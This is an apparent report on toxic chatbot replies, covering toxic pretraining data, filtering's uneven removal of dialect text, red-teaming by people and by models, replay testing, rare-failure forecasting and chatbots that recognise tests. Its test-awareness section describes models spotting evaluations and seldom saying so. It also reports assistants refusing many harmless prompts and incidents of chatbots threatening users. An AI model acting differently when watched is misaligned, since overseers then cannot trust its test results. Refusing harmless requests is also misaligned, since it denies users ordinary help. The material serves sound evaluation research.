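A fairer comparison uses weak steering on the model trained with 4chan and strong steering on the one trained without it. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 versus 19.8) and better at predicting ordinary text (a penalty of 2.65 versus 2.88). On RealToxicityPrompts, the strongly steered model was less toxic, so the 4chan model's only advantage there was that it kept more of its language ability.

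Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts an algorithm had optimised to get harmful answers. Under strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the other. With 200 attacks on each, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

### Why more examples might make toxicity easier to suppress

The proposed reason concerns how a network stores concepts. A model has many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

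Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. The dot product is 0 if two directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

Entanglement matters because steering along one direction also moves the model's activations along any direction that overlaps with it. If the directions for toxicity and talk about religion had an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from religion, and the model might become unable to discuss a church service. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be only 2 units, so the developer could steer four times as far before doing the same damage.

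The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns with too few examples became more entangled than the rest, but the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. A model trained on a collection like C4, which contains little toxic text, might therefore learn a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on OLMo 1B's activations to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 4chan posts, but accuracy rose much more in a few parts of the network, and steering acts on those parts. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model and about 6 in the other.

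This comparison used the model with 25% 4chan posts in its training data, although steering worked best at 10%. Clearer concepts are probably not the whole explanation, because steering became less effective with more 4chan data. By 25%, the model's stronger tendency to write toxic text may have outweighed the benefit of a clearer concept.

### Whether the result applies to larger models

The experiment's models were tiny by current standards and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, while a large version of OLMo 2 was trained on 4.6 trillion. Nobody has published the same experiment at that scale. Even after DPO, the best 4chan model scored 27 on ToxiGen, so these models were still far from polite.

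It is also unclear whether the share or the amount of toxic text matters. The model with 10% 4chan posts was trained on roughly two billion tokens from 4chan. OLMo 2's training data already contains about nine billion hateful tokens, according to the rough estimate from web audits. If the amount matters, ordinary web data gives a large model more than enough examples, and adding 4chan would bring no benefit. If the share matters, a developer would need hundreds of billions of tokens of abuse, which would be hard to find and to justify using.

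The experiment also had no condition free of toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues showed that C4 contains some hateful pages even after filtering. It is therefore good evidence against assuming that less toxic text always makes a better assistant, but weak evidence for adding more.

### Newer experiments with filtering

Several teams have since compared filtering with other ways of making training data safer. Most measured whether a model complies with requests for help with harmful acts such as fraud or harassment, which is related to producing offensive output but isn't the same.

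*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of them. After safety training, nearly all the models refused harmful requests. The models were then fine-tuned on school maths problems, which tends to make models refuse less often. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained only on pages scored 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered pages.

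The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They got better results by changing the harmful pages instead of just dropping them:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With moderately harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| With dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
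| With essays explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

In one example, a bare web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The new version keeps the facts, and the model learns a decent way to talk about them.

The filtered model in this experiment had fewer pages to learn from, which may partly explain its poor result. The better models may also have become too cautious. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests on their main test. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report that the finished model refused 33% of harmless prompts in their tests, about twice as many as their own models.

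Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and had a language model add short first-person reflections to each one, and to an equal amount of harmless text, in the voice of a character with good values. In the largest experiment for which they give details, they trained models with three billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Every version with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than both an unfiltered model and one that had not learned from the harmful documents.

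In a smaller experiment, the team kept the reflections but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents. The model scored hardly better than an ordinary one on a test of its values. This suggests that learning to predict hateful writing helps a model learn what is wrong with it, though the test did not measure insults or slurs.

The method does not make a model's good behaviour permanent. When the researchers trained their finished models further on chemistry lessons, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding a small number of safety examples to the lessons brought the rate back to about 2%. Since harmless lessons can undo much of the method's effect, data selection can't replace later training.

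*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that filtering is enough. In experiments on medical text, models generalised from safe data to unsafe behaviour, and neither filtering nor rewriting prevented this. Luccioni and Viviano had suggested that something similar might happen with insults.

Researchers disagree about when in pretraining to add safety material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from starting at the beginning or after the first 20%. Minder and colleagues found that starting early improved their models' values, but that adding the material in the last stage was enough for resisting jailbreaks. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models lost fewer of their refusals in later training if pretraining had ended with 500 million tokens of safety text instead of web text. On one set of unsafe prompts,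 the loss was 36% with safety text and 51% with web text. The benefits of last-stage changes are useful to a developer with a finished base model, because repeating that stage costs much less than repeating all of pretraining.

Copilot's bizarre threats in 2024 probably drew on stories about machines that enslave people, and a developer could try to remove such stories from the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that training on text about badly behaved AI can make a model behave badly, and that adding documents about well-behaved AI helped more than filtering alone. A filter would also have to remove a good deal of science fiction and much of the serious writing about AI safety.

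### Why hate differs from dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when developers want to keep a model from knowing something. If they remove every page on how to culture a dangerous virus, the model will struggle to explain the process. The case is weaker for hate, which depends more on attitude than on knowledge. A model can learn the relevant words from news reports and learn how people express contempt from ordinary quarrels.

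*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains why this affects later training. A model that has never seen medical terms can easily learn to refuse medical questions, because it only has to detect unfamiliar words. But a model trained on filtered web text has still seen most of the words in hateful posts. To refuse hateful requests, it must recognise hateful uses of familiar words, and filtering has removed many of the examples it could have learned this from.

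The same study found that removing individual tokens about a dangerous subject made it easier to train the model to refuse questions on that subject, while removing whole documents made it harder. This may not hold for offensive language, since a hateful sentence is still hateful after the slur is deleted.

### Labelling offensive text instead of removing it

A developer who wants a model to recognise hate without repeating it can keep offensive text in the training data and label it. The simplest method is to add a sentence before each document saying whether the document is toxic. When people use the model, the software puts the "non-toxic" label before their prompt. This is similar to using the Wikipedia code with CTRL, which made its output milder.

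Li and colleagues tried this method with OLMo 1B. Labels reduced the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the *RealToxicityPrompts* score only from 31.2 to 30.1. Half a sentence of offensive web text was apparently enough to outweigh the label, as it had been for CTRL.

Maini and colleagues scattered a warning token through harmful passages. While the model writes a reply, the software can compare several possible continuations and drop the half it estimates are most likely to produce the warning token next. Models that had learned this token in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the maths training, compared with about 30% for models that had learned it only later. Labels therefore seem to work better if they are present while the model is learning the harmful text.

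Another method hides nothing from the model but changes what it learns to predict. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, leave toxic passages in the context but avoid rewarding the model for predicting them. In its simplest form, the training penalty becomes

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), summed only over tokens wₜ that are not high-risk

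Models became better at recognising toxic text without writing more of it when training rewarded them for predicting the text that follows a toxic passage, but not the passage itself. For example, if a forum post contains a slur and the next person replies, "Don't call people that," training rewards the model for predicting the reply but not the slur. The model can predict the reply better if it recognises that the slur was offensive.

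The two teams measured different abilities, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiment in which reflections did little good unless the model also learned to predict the harmful documents. A model may learn to recognise hate from other people's reactions to it and still need to model hateful writers to learn a contrasting set of values. Measuring both abilities in the same models would help to settle whether the results conflict.

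Labelling and removing toxic text both depend on identifying it correctly, but mistakes have different effects. If a classifier wrongly removes a page, the model isn't trained on it. A model trained on a page wrongly labelled toxic still learns the facts and dialect in it, though it may also learn to associate the people who write that way with toxicity.

Mendu and colleagues built a classifier that could reduce such mistakes. For each kind of harm, it places a page in one of three groups: safe, about the harm, or harmful in itself. A history of lynching and a post that celebrates lynching would get different labels. When tested against GPT-4o's labels, it was right about 88% of the pages it labeled harmful, and it found 81% of the harmful pages. However, GPT-4o itself misses many hateful pages, so the classifier probably misses more than 19% of harmful pages.

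### Whose writing the filters remove

Crude filters remove a lot of harmless writing, and some groups lose much more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist of "bad" words. The blocklist was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

The team used a program that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. The exact figures are uncertain because the program was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on other text. However, its errors would have to be enormous to explain all of the nearly sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates.

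Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents belonged to groups that were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed documents that used the words "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

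A blocklist also penalises long documents. If each word has a chance r of being on the list, a page of n words survives with a probability of

(1 − r)ⁿ

which falls quickly as n grows. If one word in 5,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 92% chance of surviving and a 4,000-word page has a 45% chance. The published totals for C4 fit this pattern. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The removed documents were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average. A single swearword in a long interview can cost the model the entire interview.

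A blocklist reduces toxic output less than a classifier does for the amount of text it removes. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, C4's blocklist removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by 26%. Filtering out documents that scored above 0.7 on the Perspective classifier removed only 14% of the text and reduced toxic output by 24%. This comparison supports Dodge and colleagues' recommendation against using blocklists at all.

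Classifiers don't solve the problem of dialect, however. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Using several such filters in a row can compound the loss. If each of three filters independently keeps 90% of one group's pages and 70% of another's, 73% of the first group's pages will remain and 34% of the second's.

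The text left after filtering may also poorly represent how people speak. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to read samples from C4. The readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, though they seldom agreed on which ones. A model trained on such data may learn a caricature of the dialect, and may be more likely to produce it when a user writes in the dialect.

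Keeping more pages would help only if developers also chose better sources. Most of the filters ranked transcripts of real conversations above tweets and song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues therefore think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, and they recommend involving speakers of the dialect in that choice. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand them, so a model needs good examples of a dialect even if it rarely writes in it.

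### What developers do now

Most developers still filter their training data, many of them lightly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* says most pretraining filters use simple rules, such as blocking certain addresses or explicit profanity, and remove only a small amount of harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a developer's account, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining. The developer leaves separate filters for individual harms to future work and relies on a second model with its own safety training to shape the finished assistant's behaviour.

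Open projects disclose much more about their data choices than commercial ones do. The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, the training collection for its first OLMo models, with classifiers that removed text they scored as hateful or sexual. The Swiss project Apertus trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed roughly the most toxic 5% of web documents in each. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, also uses toxicity classifiers, although its makers chose its sources mainly for their legal status. Text that is legal to use can still be offensive, and many public-domain books are old enough to contain racist views that were common at the time.

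None of these policies keeps a fixed balance between groups of writers. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language made up 0.12% of the documents in Dolma but only 0.02% in the main collection for OLMo 2. Their method overcounts in both, because many of the texts it flagged had no features of the dialect, but the sixfold drop is probably too large to be an error. The lowest share, 0.0009%, was in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with high educational value. Developers like such collections because they improve test scores and contain less toxicity, but developers could easily overlook that almost no African American Language is left.

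The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the large public collections they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of text scraped, though small companies can list fewer. They must also disclose whether they trained on their own users' data or on text generated by other models, and describe how they removed illegal content.

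The template would help outsiders find out whether a model had trained on a large forum such as 4chan, but not how many of the forum's posts survived filtering. It also covers illegal content, but most offensive text is legal. A company can therefore comply fully without publishing its toxicity threshold or the share of text in each dialect that its filters removed. Those two figures would be more useful for understanding offensive replies than a long list of domains, and a developer that already runs the filters could calculate them easily.

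### Live posts are training data's close relative

Filtering the pretraining data doesn't stop a chatbot from picking up offensive text when it searches social media while answering. Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 are an example, because it had instructions to match the tone of the posts around it.

Retrieving social-media posts is therefore a choice of data source, and developers should examine it as carefully as the choice of pretraining text. It may need more care in one respect, because a retrieved post may be one of five texts the model receives just before it answers, while a pretraining document is one of billions and has a tiny effect on any particular reply. People can also write posts in the hope that a chatbot will soon repeat them, as Grok's users did with their profiles.

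Heavy filtering could even make retrieval riskier. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on the most filtered text were the worst at recognising disguised hate, and live posts contain plenty of it. A model trained without toxic text is less familiar with the toxic posts it will read when connected to a social network.

Retrieval is much easier to fix than pretraining. A developer can exclude profiles, prefer established news sites or run a classifier on each post before the model receives it. These changes take effect at once, without retraining. The classifier will still misjudge some posts in certain dialects and some that quote hate to rebut it. Losing a few posts hardly matters when a user asks about baseball statistics, but if the user asks how people are reacting to a racist attack, the filter could remove most of the relevant evidence.

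### Choosing data for a base model and for an assistant

The best choice depends on whether the developer controls what happens after pretraining. The 4chan experiment allows a rough calculation. Suppose DPO works as intended for a share 1 − f of replies, and that for the remaining share f the model behaves like the original base model. On ToxiGen, the average scores would be

no 4chan: 38.9 × (1 − f) + 41.4 × f

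10% 4chan: 27.5 × (1 − f) + 49.5 × f

The two are equal when f is about 0.58, so the model with 4chan posts in its training data would be less toxic overall unless its later training failed for more than 58% of replies. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the break-even point is about 53%. These figures come from small models and shouldn't guide decisions about large ones, but they show why two sensible developers could make opposite choices.

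A developer who releases a base model can't control how others train or use it. Some people will use it without further training, so it makes sense to judge the model by its raw output and to filter pages that promote hate out of its training data. Filtering gives limited protection against someone who wants a hateful model, since that person can train it further on hateful text, as researchers did with GPT-2. Filtering does more for people who want ordinary text and would rather not check every sentence.

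But others will use the same base model to build assistants and moderation tools, and they need it to recognise hate. Labelling offensive text instead of removing it is a reasonable compromise. The developer could also publish the removed pages' addresses and scores, or release filtered and unfiltered versions of the data, so that a team building a moderation tool could restore what it needs. Either would make the web's worst pages easier to find, so the developer might limit access to researchers who apply.

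A company that hosts its own assistant controls the later training, the system prompt and the filters on replies. It should judge its training data by how the finished assistant behaves, because the base model that looks worst may produce the best assistant. In the 4chan experiment, a developer who compared only base models would have rejected the version that DPO improved most.

This doesn't mean the company should seek out abuse to add. Ordinary web data already contains a lot of it, and the evidence for adding more comes from models with one billion weights. A more cautious plan would keep pages that discuss or rebut hate, remove spam and repeated copies of hateful posts, and label most of what remains. The company could then train two small models, one with the labelled pages and one without, put both through its usual later training, and compare them before paying for the full-sized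 version. Minder and colleagues found that some benefits of their method appeared only in the larger of their two models, so finding no difference in a small trial wouldn't prove that the data doesn't matter.

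## How chatbots should be tested for offensive replies

A developer who judges training data by how the finished chatbot behaves needs a reliable way to measure that behaviour. Some tests measure whether a determined person can get an offensive reply out of a chatbot, while others estimate how often ordinary users get one. A chatbot that rarely offends ordinary users can still give offensive replies to someone who tries hard to get them.

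OpenAI has published results for the same models on both difficult prompts and ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave hateful replies to 5.7% of a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. In ordinary ChatGPT use, an automated grader found hateful content in 0.039% of replies. The rate on the difficult prompts was about 146 times the rate in ordinary use.

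Failure rates on difficult test prompts and in real use can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the difficult prompts but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies in real use. A developer who ran only the difficult prompts would have expected an improvement.

### Asking people to provoke chatbots

Researchers at Facebook first tried this kind of test on a toxicity classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. The team retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it, then asked people to fool it again, for three rounds. None of the sampled messages that fooled the classifier contained profanity, compared with 13% of sampled messages from people who weren't trying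 to fool one. The messages that fooled it also used more negation and figures of speech.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied the method to chatbots. Crowdworkers tried to goad a bot into unsafe replies during 14-turn conversations. The team collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. If the bots wrote half of the messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

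Anthropic ran a much larger version, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get bad replies from models with 2.7 to 52 billion weights. Larger models were no easier or harder to provoke than small ones, except that among models trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, the larger ones resisted better. Putting examples of good behaviour in the context made little difference, although the team's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that it worked well. A fixed set of prompts can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it is against people who adapt.

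The results aren't ordinary rates of offensive replies, because at each turn the crowdworker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. If each reply had a 5% chance of being offensive, the crowdworker would see at least one offensive reply in 9.75% of turns (1 − 0.95²). About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the results also depend heavily on their ideas.

### Having models write the prompts

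Paying people to write test questions is expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write them. They gave it the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated 500,000 questions. They then put each question to a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

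Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions that Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers had written. Even if all of the roughly 11,500 offensive questions had received offensive replies, nearly 7,000 of the flagged replies would still have followed inoffensive questions. When asked for two things it loved about the user, for instance, the chatbot replied that the user wasn't an idiot, "unlike some humans". The chatbot was a base model with a written prompt, so its rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

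The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for getting offensive replies. The rate of offensive replies rose more than tenfold, to above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The chatbot was unchanged, so the increase came from the new questions, which mostly found the same fault repeatedly.

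Tests like this can also help trace a reply to its source. The chatbot told a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data, where a developer could find and remove it.

Newer tools, such as Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automate the whole conversation. In Petri, one model, the auditor, follows a written scenario and plays the user, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios and two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each chatbot. Three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores. The chance of finding a rare fault depends on the number of transcripts rather than the number of scores, because scoring the same conversation three times doesn't show how the chatbot would reply in other conversations.

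Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on which scenarios people wrote. Petri also tests mainly for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests, so a developer worried about insults would need to add scenarios for them.

### Whether a provoked reply counts

Littman's complaint about people who goad chatbots also applies to these tests. If a tester works for an hour to extract a slur, the slur may reflect the tester rather than the chatbot. The questions about invisibility support this objection because they show how much a result can depend on the person or model asking.

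Testers usually justify abusive test prompts by saying that a public chatbot will meet abusive users anyway. Xu and colleagues cite older studies suggesting that one in ten conversations with chatbots may include unprovoked abuse from the user. They also cite a finding that people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with each other. These figures predate the use of chatbots for office work and homework, so the rate is probably lower now. But even if only one conversation in 1,000 were abusive, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have 1,000 abusive ones.

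Test results are convincing only if the testers try about as hard as real provokers would. A slur that took a specialist 200 attempts is a minor concern for a chatbot that tutors students privately, but it is more serious for one that posts in public, where a single slur can reach millions of people. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made, how long the conversations were and whether they could discard replies. It also helps to have the same testers put the same effort into two chatbots, because if only one produces slurs, the testers can't be the reason for the difference.

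### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI estimates what ordinary users will see from an unreleased model by replaying old conversations through it. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says it removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The team cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate and harassment. The team uses the share of bad replies as a forecast, which it can check after release.

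For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 25 hateful replies per 100,000, and the actual rate was 39. For harassment, the forecast was 37 and the actual rate was 63. Replaying was better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

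Across all 20 categories, the forecasts of exact rates were on average no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. The worst forecast, for how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. The team attributes most of its large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

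Replaying also has limits that better software would not remove. The new model writes only one reply, and the earlier replies all come from the old model. If the new model would have started to become offensive in its third reply, a replay that begins at the tenth still starts from a conversation that the old model kept polite. The method is therefore a weak test for cases like Bing's, in which the user and chatbot prompted each other over many turns. The rate of 39 per 100,000 also includes replies to people who asked for hateful text, so it doesn't measure how often people get such text without asking.

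Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT data. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, but not to detect a modest improvement.

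### How many harmless prompts a test needs

Suppose a chatbot replies offensively to one harmless prompt in 10,000. If it receives ten million harmless prompts a day, it will offend 1,000 times a day. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts will probably find nothing, because the chance of no offensive replies is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean results that so long a run would happen only 5% of the time at that rate:

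(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, n clean results rule out rates above 3/n. A single offensive reply raises the requirement to about 47,000 prompts.

The 30,000 prompts have to be different. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 is risky, meaning that it gets an offensive reply 10% of the time, and the others never get one, the average rate is again one in 10,000. A tester who tried 30 prompts 1,000 times each would also have 30,000 replies, but there is a 97% chance that none of the 30 prompts would be risky (0.999³⁰). Repeated samples are useful once a tester has a risky prompt, because 30 tries have a 96% chance of exposing it, compared with 10% for one try.

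These figures assume that the tester recognises every offensive reply. If a classifier finds only 60% of them, the test needs 50,000 prompts instead of 30,000. False alarms are a smaller problem, because a 0.2% error rate would produce only about 60 among 30,000 replies, and a person can read and discard those. Misses are harder to find, since reading 1,000 unflagged replies at random would rarely turn one up. Testers can instead measure the miss rate by running the classifier on replies that people have already judged offensive.

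### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each prompt will produce a bad reply, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad reply will usually look safe in a single try, but it is much more likely to produce one than a prompt with a 1 in a billion chance.

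The team found that the probability for the riskiest prompt grows in a regular way with the number of prompts. If p(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, then approximately

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that testers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in their sample. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of getting an offensive reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −log p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the value by two-thirds. Two more such increases bring it to about 2.05, which means that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have a 13% chance. The tester would have good reason to expect trouble after release even if no reply in the test was offensive.

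When the team used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error, but a test that finds nothing gives no estimate for the riskiest prompt.

The team studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other things, but did not test insults. It could usually calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly, but an insult can be worded in so many ways that a developer would have to sample replies instead. Sampling 3,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts would mean generating three million replies. The method also relies on future prompts resembling the tested ones. A developer using prompts collected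 in November 2022 could not have predicted the effect of DAN, which users invented a month later.

### Chatbots that recognise tests

A chatbot that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does with users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. This strongly supports building tests from real conversations. However, the conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

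A model's comments are an unreliable guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic. A higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that a model's silence doesn't prove it is unaware.

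Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because people are watching or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. But only 21 of its 140 comparisons on a standard set of harmful requests showed a statistically significant effect of framing. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models.

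Most of this research concerns harmful requests, so the effect on insults is uncertain, but a chatbot's ability to recognise tests could make a clean result much less informative. Suppose a chatbot recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and always answers those politely, but replies offensively to one in 10,000 of the rest. Only a fifth of the prompts are then informative, so the tester needs 150,000 clean results instead of 30,000. If the chatbot recognises every prompt, no number of clean results is enough.

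Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that rejects implausible messages from the auditor, and rewrote many of the scenarios. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models seem to have missed them.

Tests are also more realistic when they use the real product's materials. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. In a test of realism, the audits' win rate against real transcripts rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. A later add-on to Petri runs the chatbot with its real system prompt and the software that normally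 surrounds it.

### What developers should report

A single rate of offensive replies is nearly meaningless, because a developer can halve it by adding enough easy prompts. A useful report would contain:

- Separate results for harmless, borderline and provoking prompts. Borderline prompts raise subjects such as race or religion without asking for anything offensive.
- Separate results for single messages and long conversations. In simulated conversations, Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies became more common as a hostile user continued, and that each one made another more likely.
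- The number of different prompts and the number of replies to each.
- Results for the chatbot as users will meet it, with the same system prompt, filters and retrieved material. If it reads social media, some of the retrieved posts should be hateful.
- New results after every change to the system prompt.
- The number of flagged replies that people confirmed as offensive, and an estimate of how many the classifier missed.

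Retesting after every change need not take many prompts, because the faults that make headlines are usually frequent enough to show up in a small test. If a new instruction made the chatbot reply offensively to one harmless prompt in 500, a test with 1,500 prompts would have a 95% chance of catching it. Detecting a rise from one offensive reply in 10,000 to two would take about 235,000 prompts for each version, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level.

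### Which public failures these tests would have caught

| Failure | Test most likely to catch it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tay repeats slurs (2016) | Provoking prompts | Harmless prompts |
| Bing declares its love (2023) | Long conversations that people read | Single messages, toxicity classifiers |
| Copilot threatens users (2024) | Borderline prompts with false premises, sampled repeatedly | Replays of earlier conversations |
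| Grok brings up "white genocide" (May 2025) | Harmless prompts after the prompt change, with people reading the replies | Tests before the change, toxicity classifiers |
| Grok praises Hitler (July 2025) | Retesting with hateful threads in the context | Prompts without surrounding posts |
| Grok writes vulgar abuse (March 2026) | Provoking prompts | Harmless prompts |
| Grok repeats accusations from profiles (August 2026) | Hostile text in retrieved material | Prompts without retrieved material |
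| Grok writes gibberish (August 2026) | Monitoring of the live chatbot | All tests before release |

The table makes testing look more effective than it is, because the right test is easy to name once we know what went wrong. Microsoft did test Tay. Perez and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Copilot's prompt would have been similarly hard to guess, although a tester who had thought of it would probably have needed only a few tries to get the offensive reply.

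Testing could easily have detected Grok's May 2025 failure, but might not have prevented it. The employee who changed Grok's instructions bypassed xAI's review process and could also have bypassed a test within it. A program that regularly asks the live chatbot ordinary questions would be harder to bypass. If one reply in 20 brought up South African politics unprompted, 100 questions would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such reply. The program would have to check whether each reply answered the question, rather than search for offensive words. The same check could catch gibberish if the fault was common enough.

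Testing would have been least useful in March 2026. A few requests for vulgar football jokes would have shown the kind of jokes Grok produced, but xAI already advertised its chatbot as less restrained than its rivals. A test can only count replies that the developer has decided are unacceptable, so xAI would first have had to decide that jokes about Hillsborough were unacceptable.
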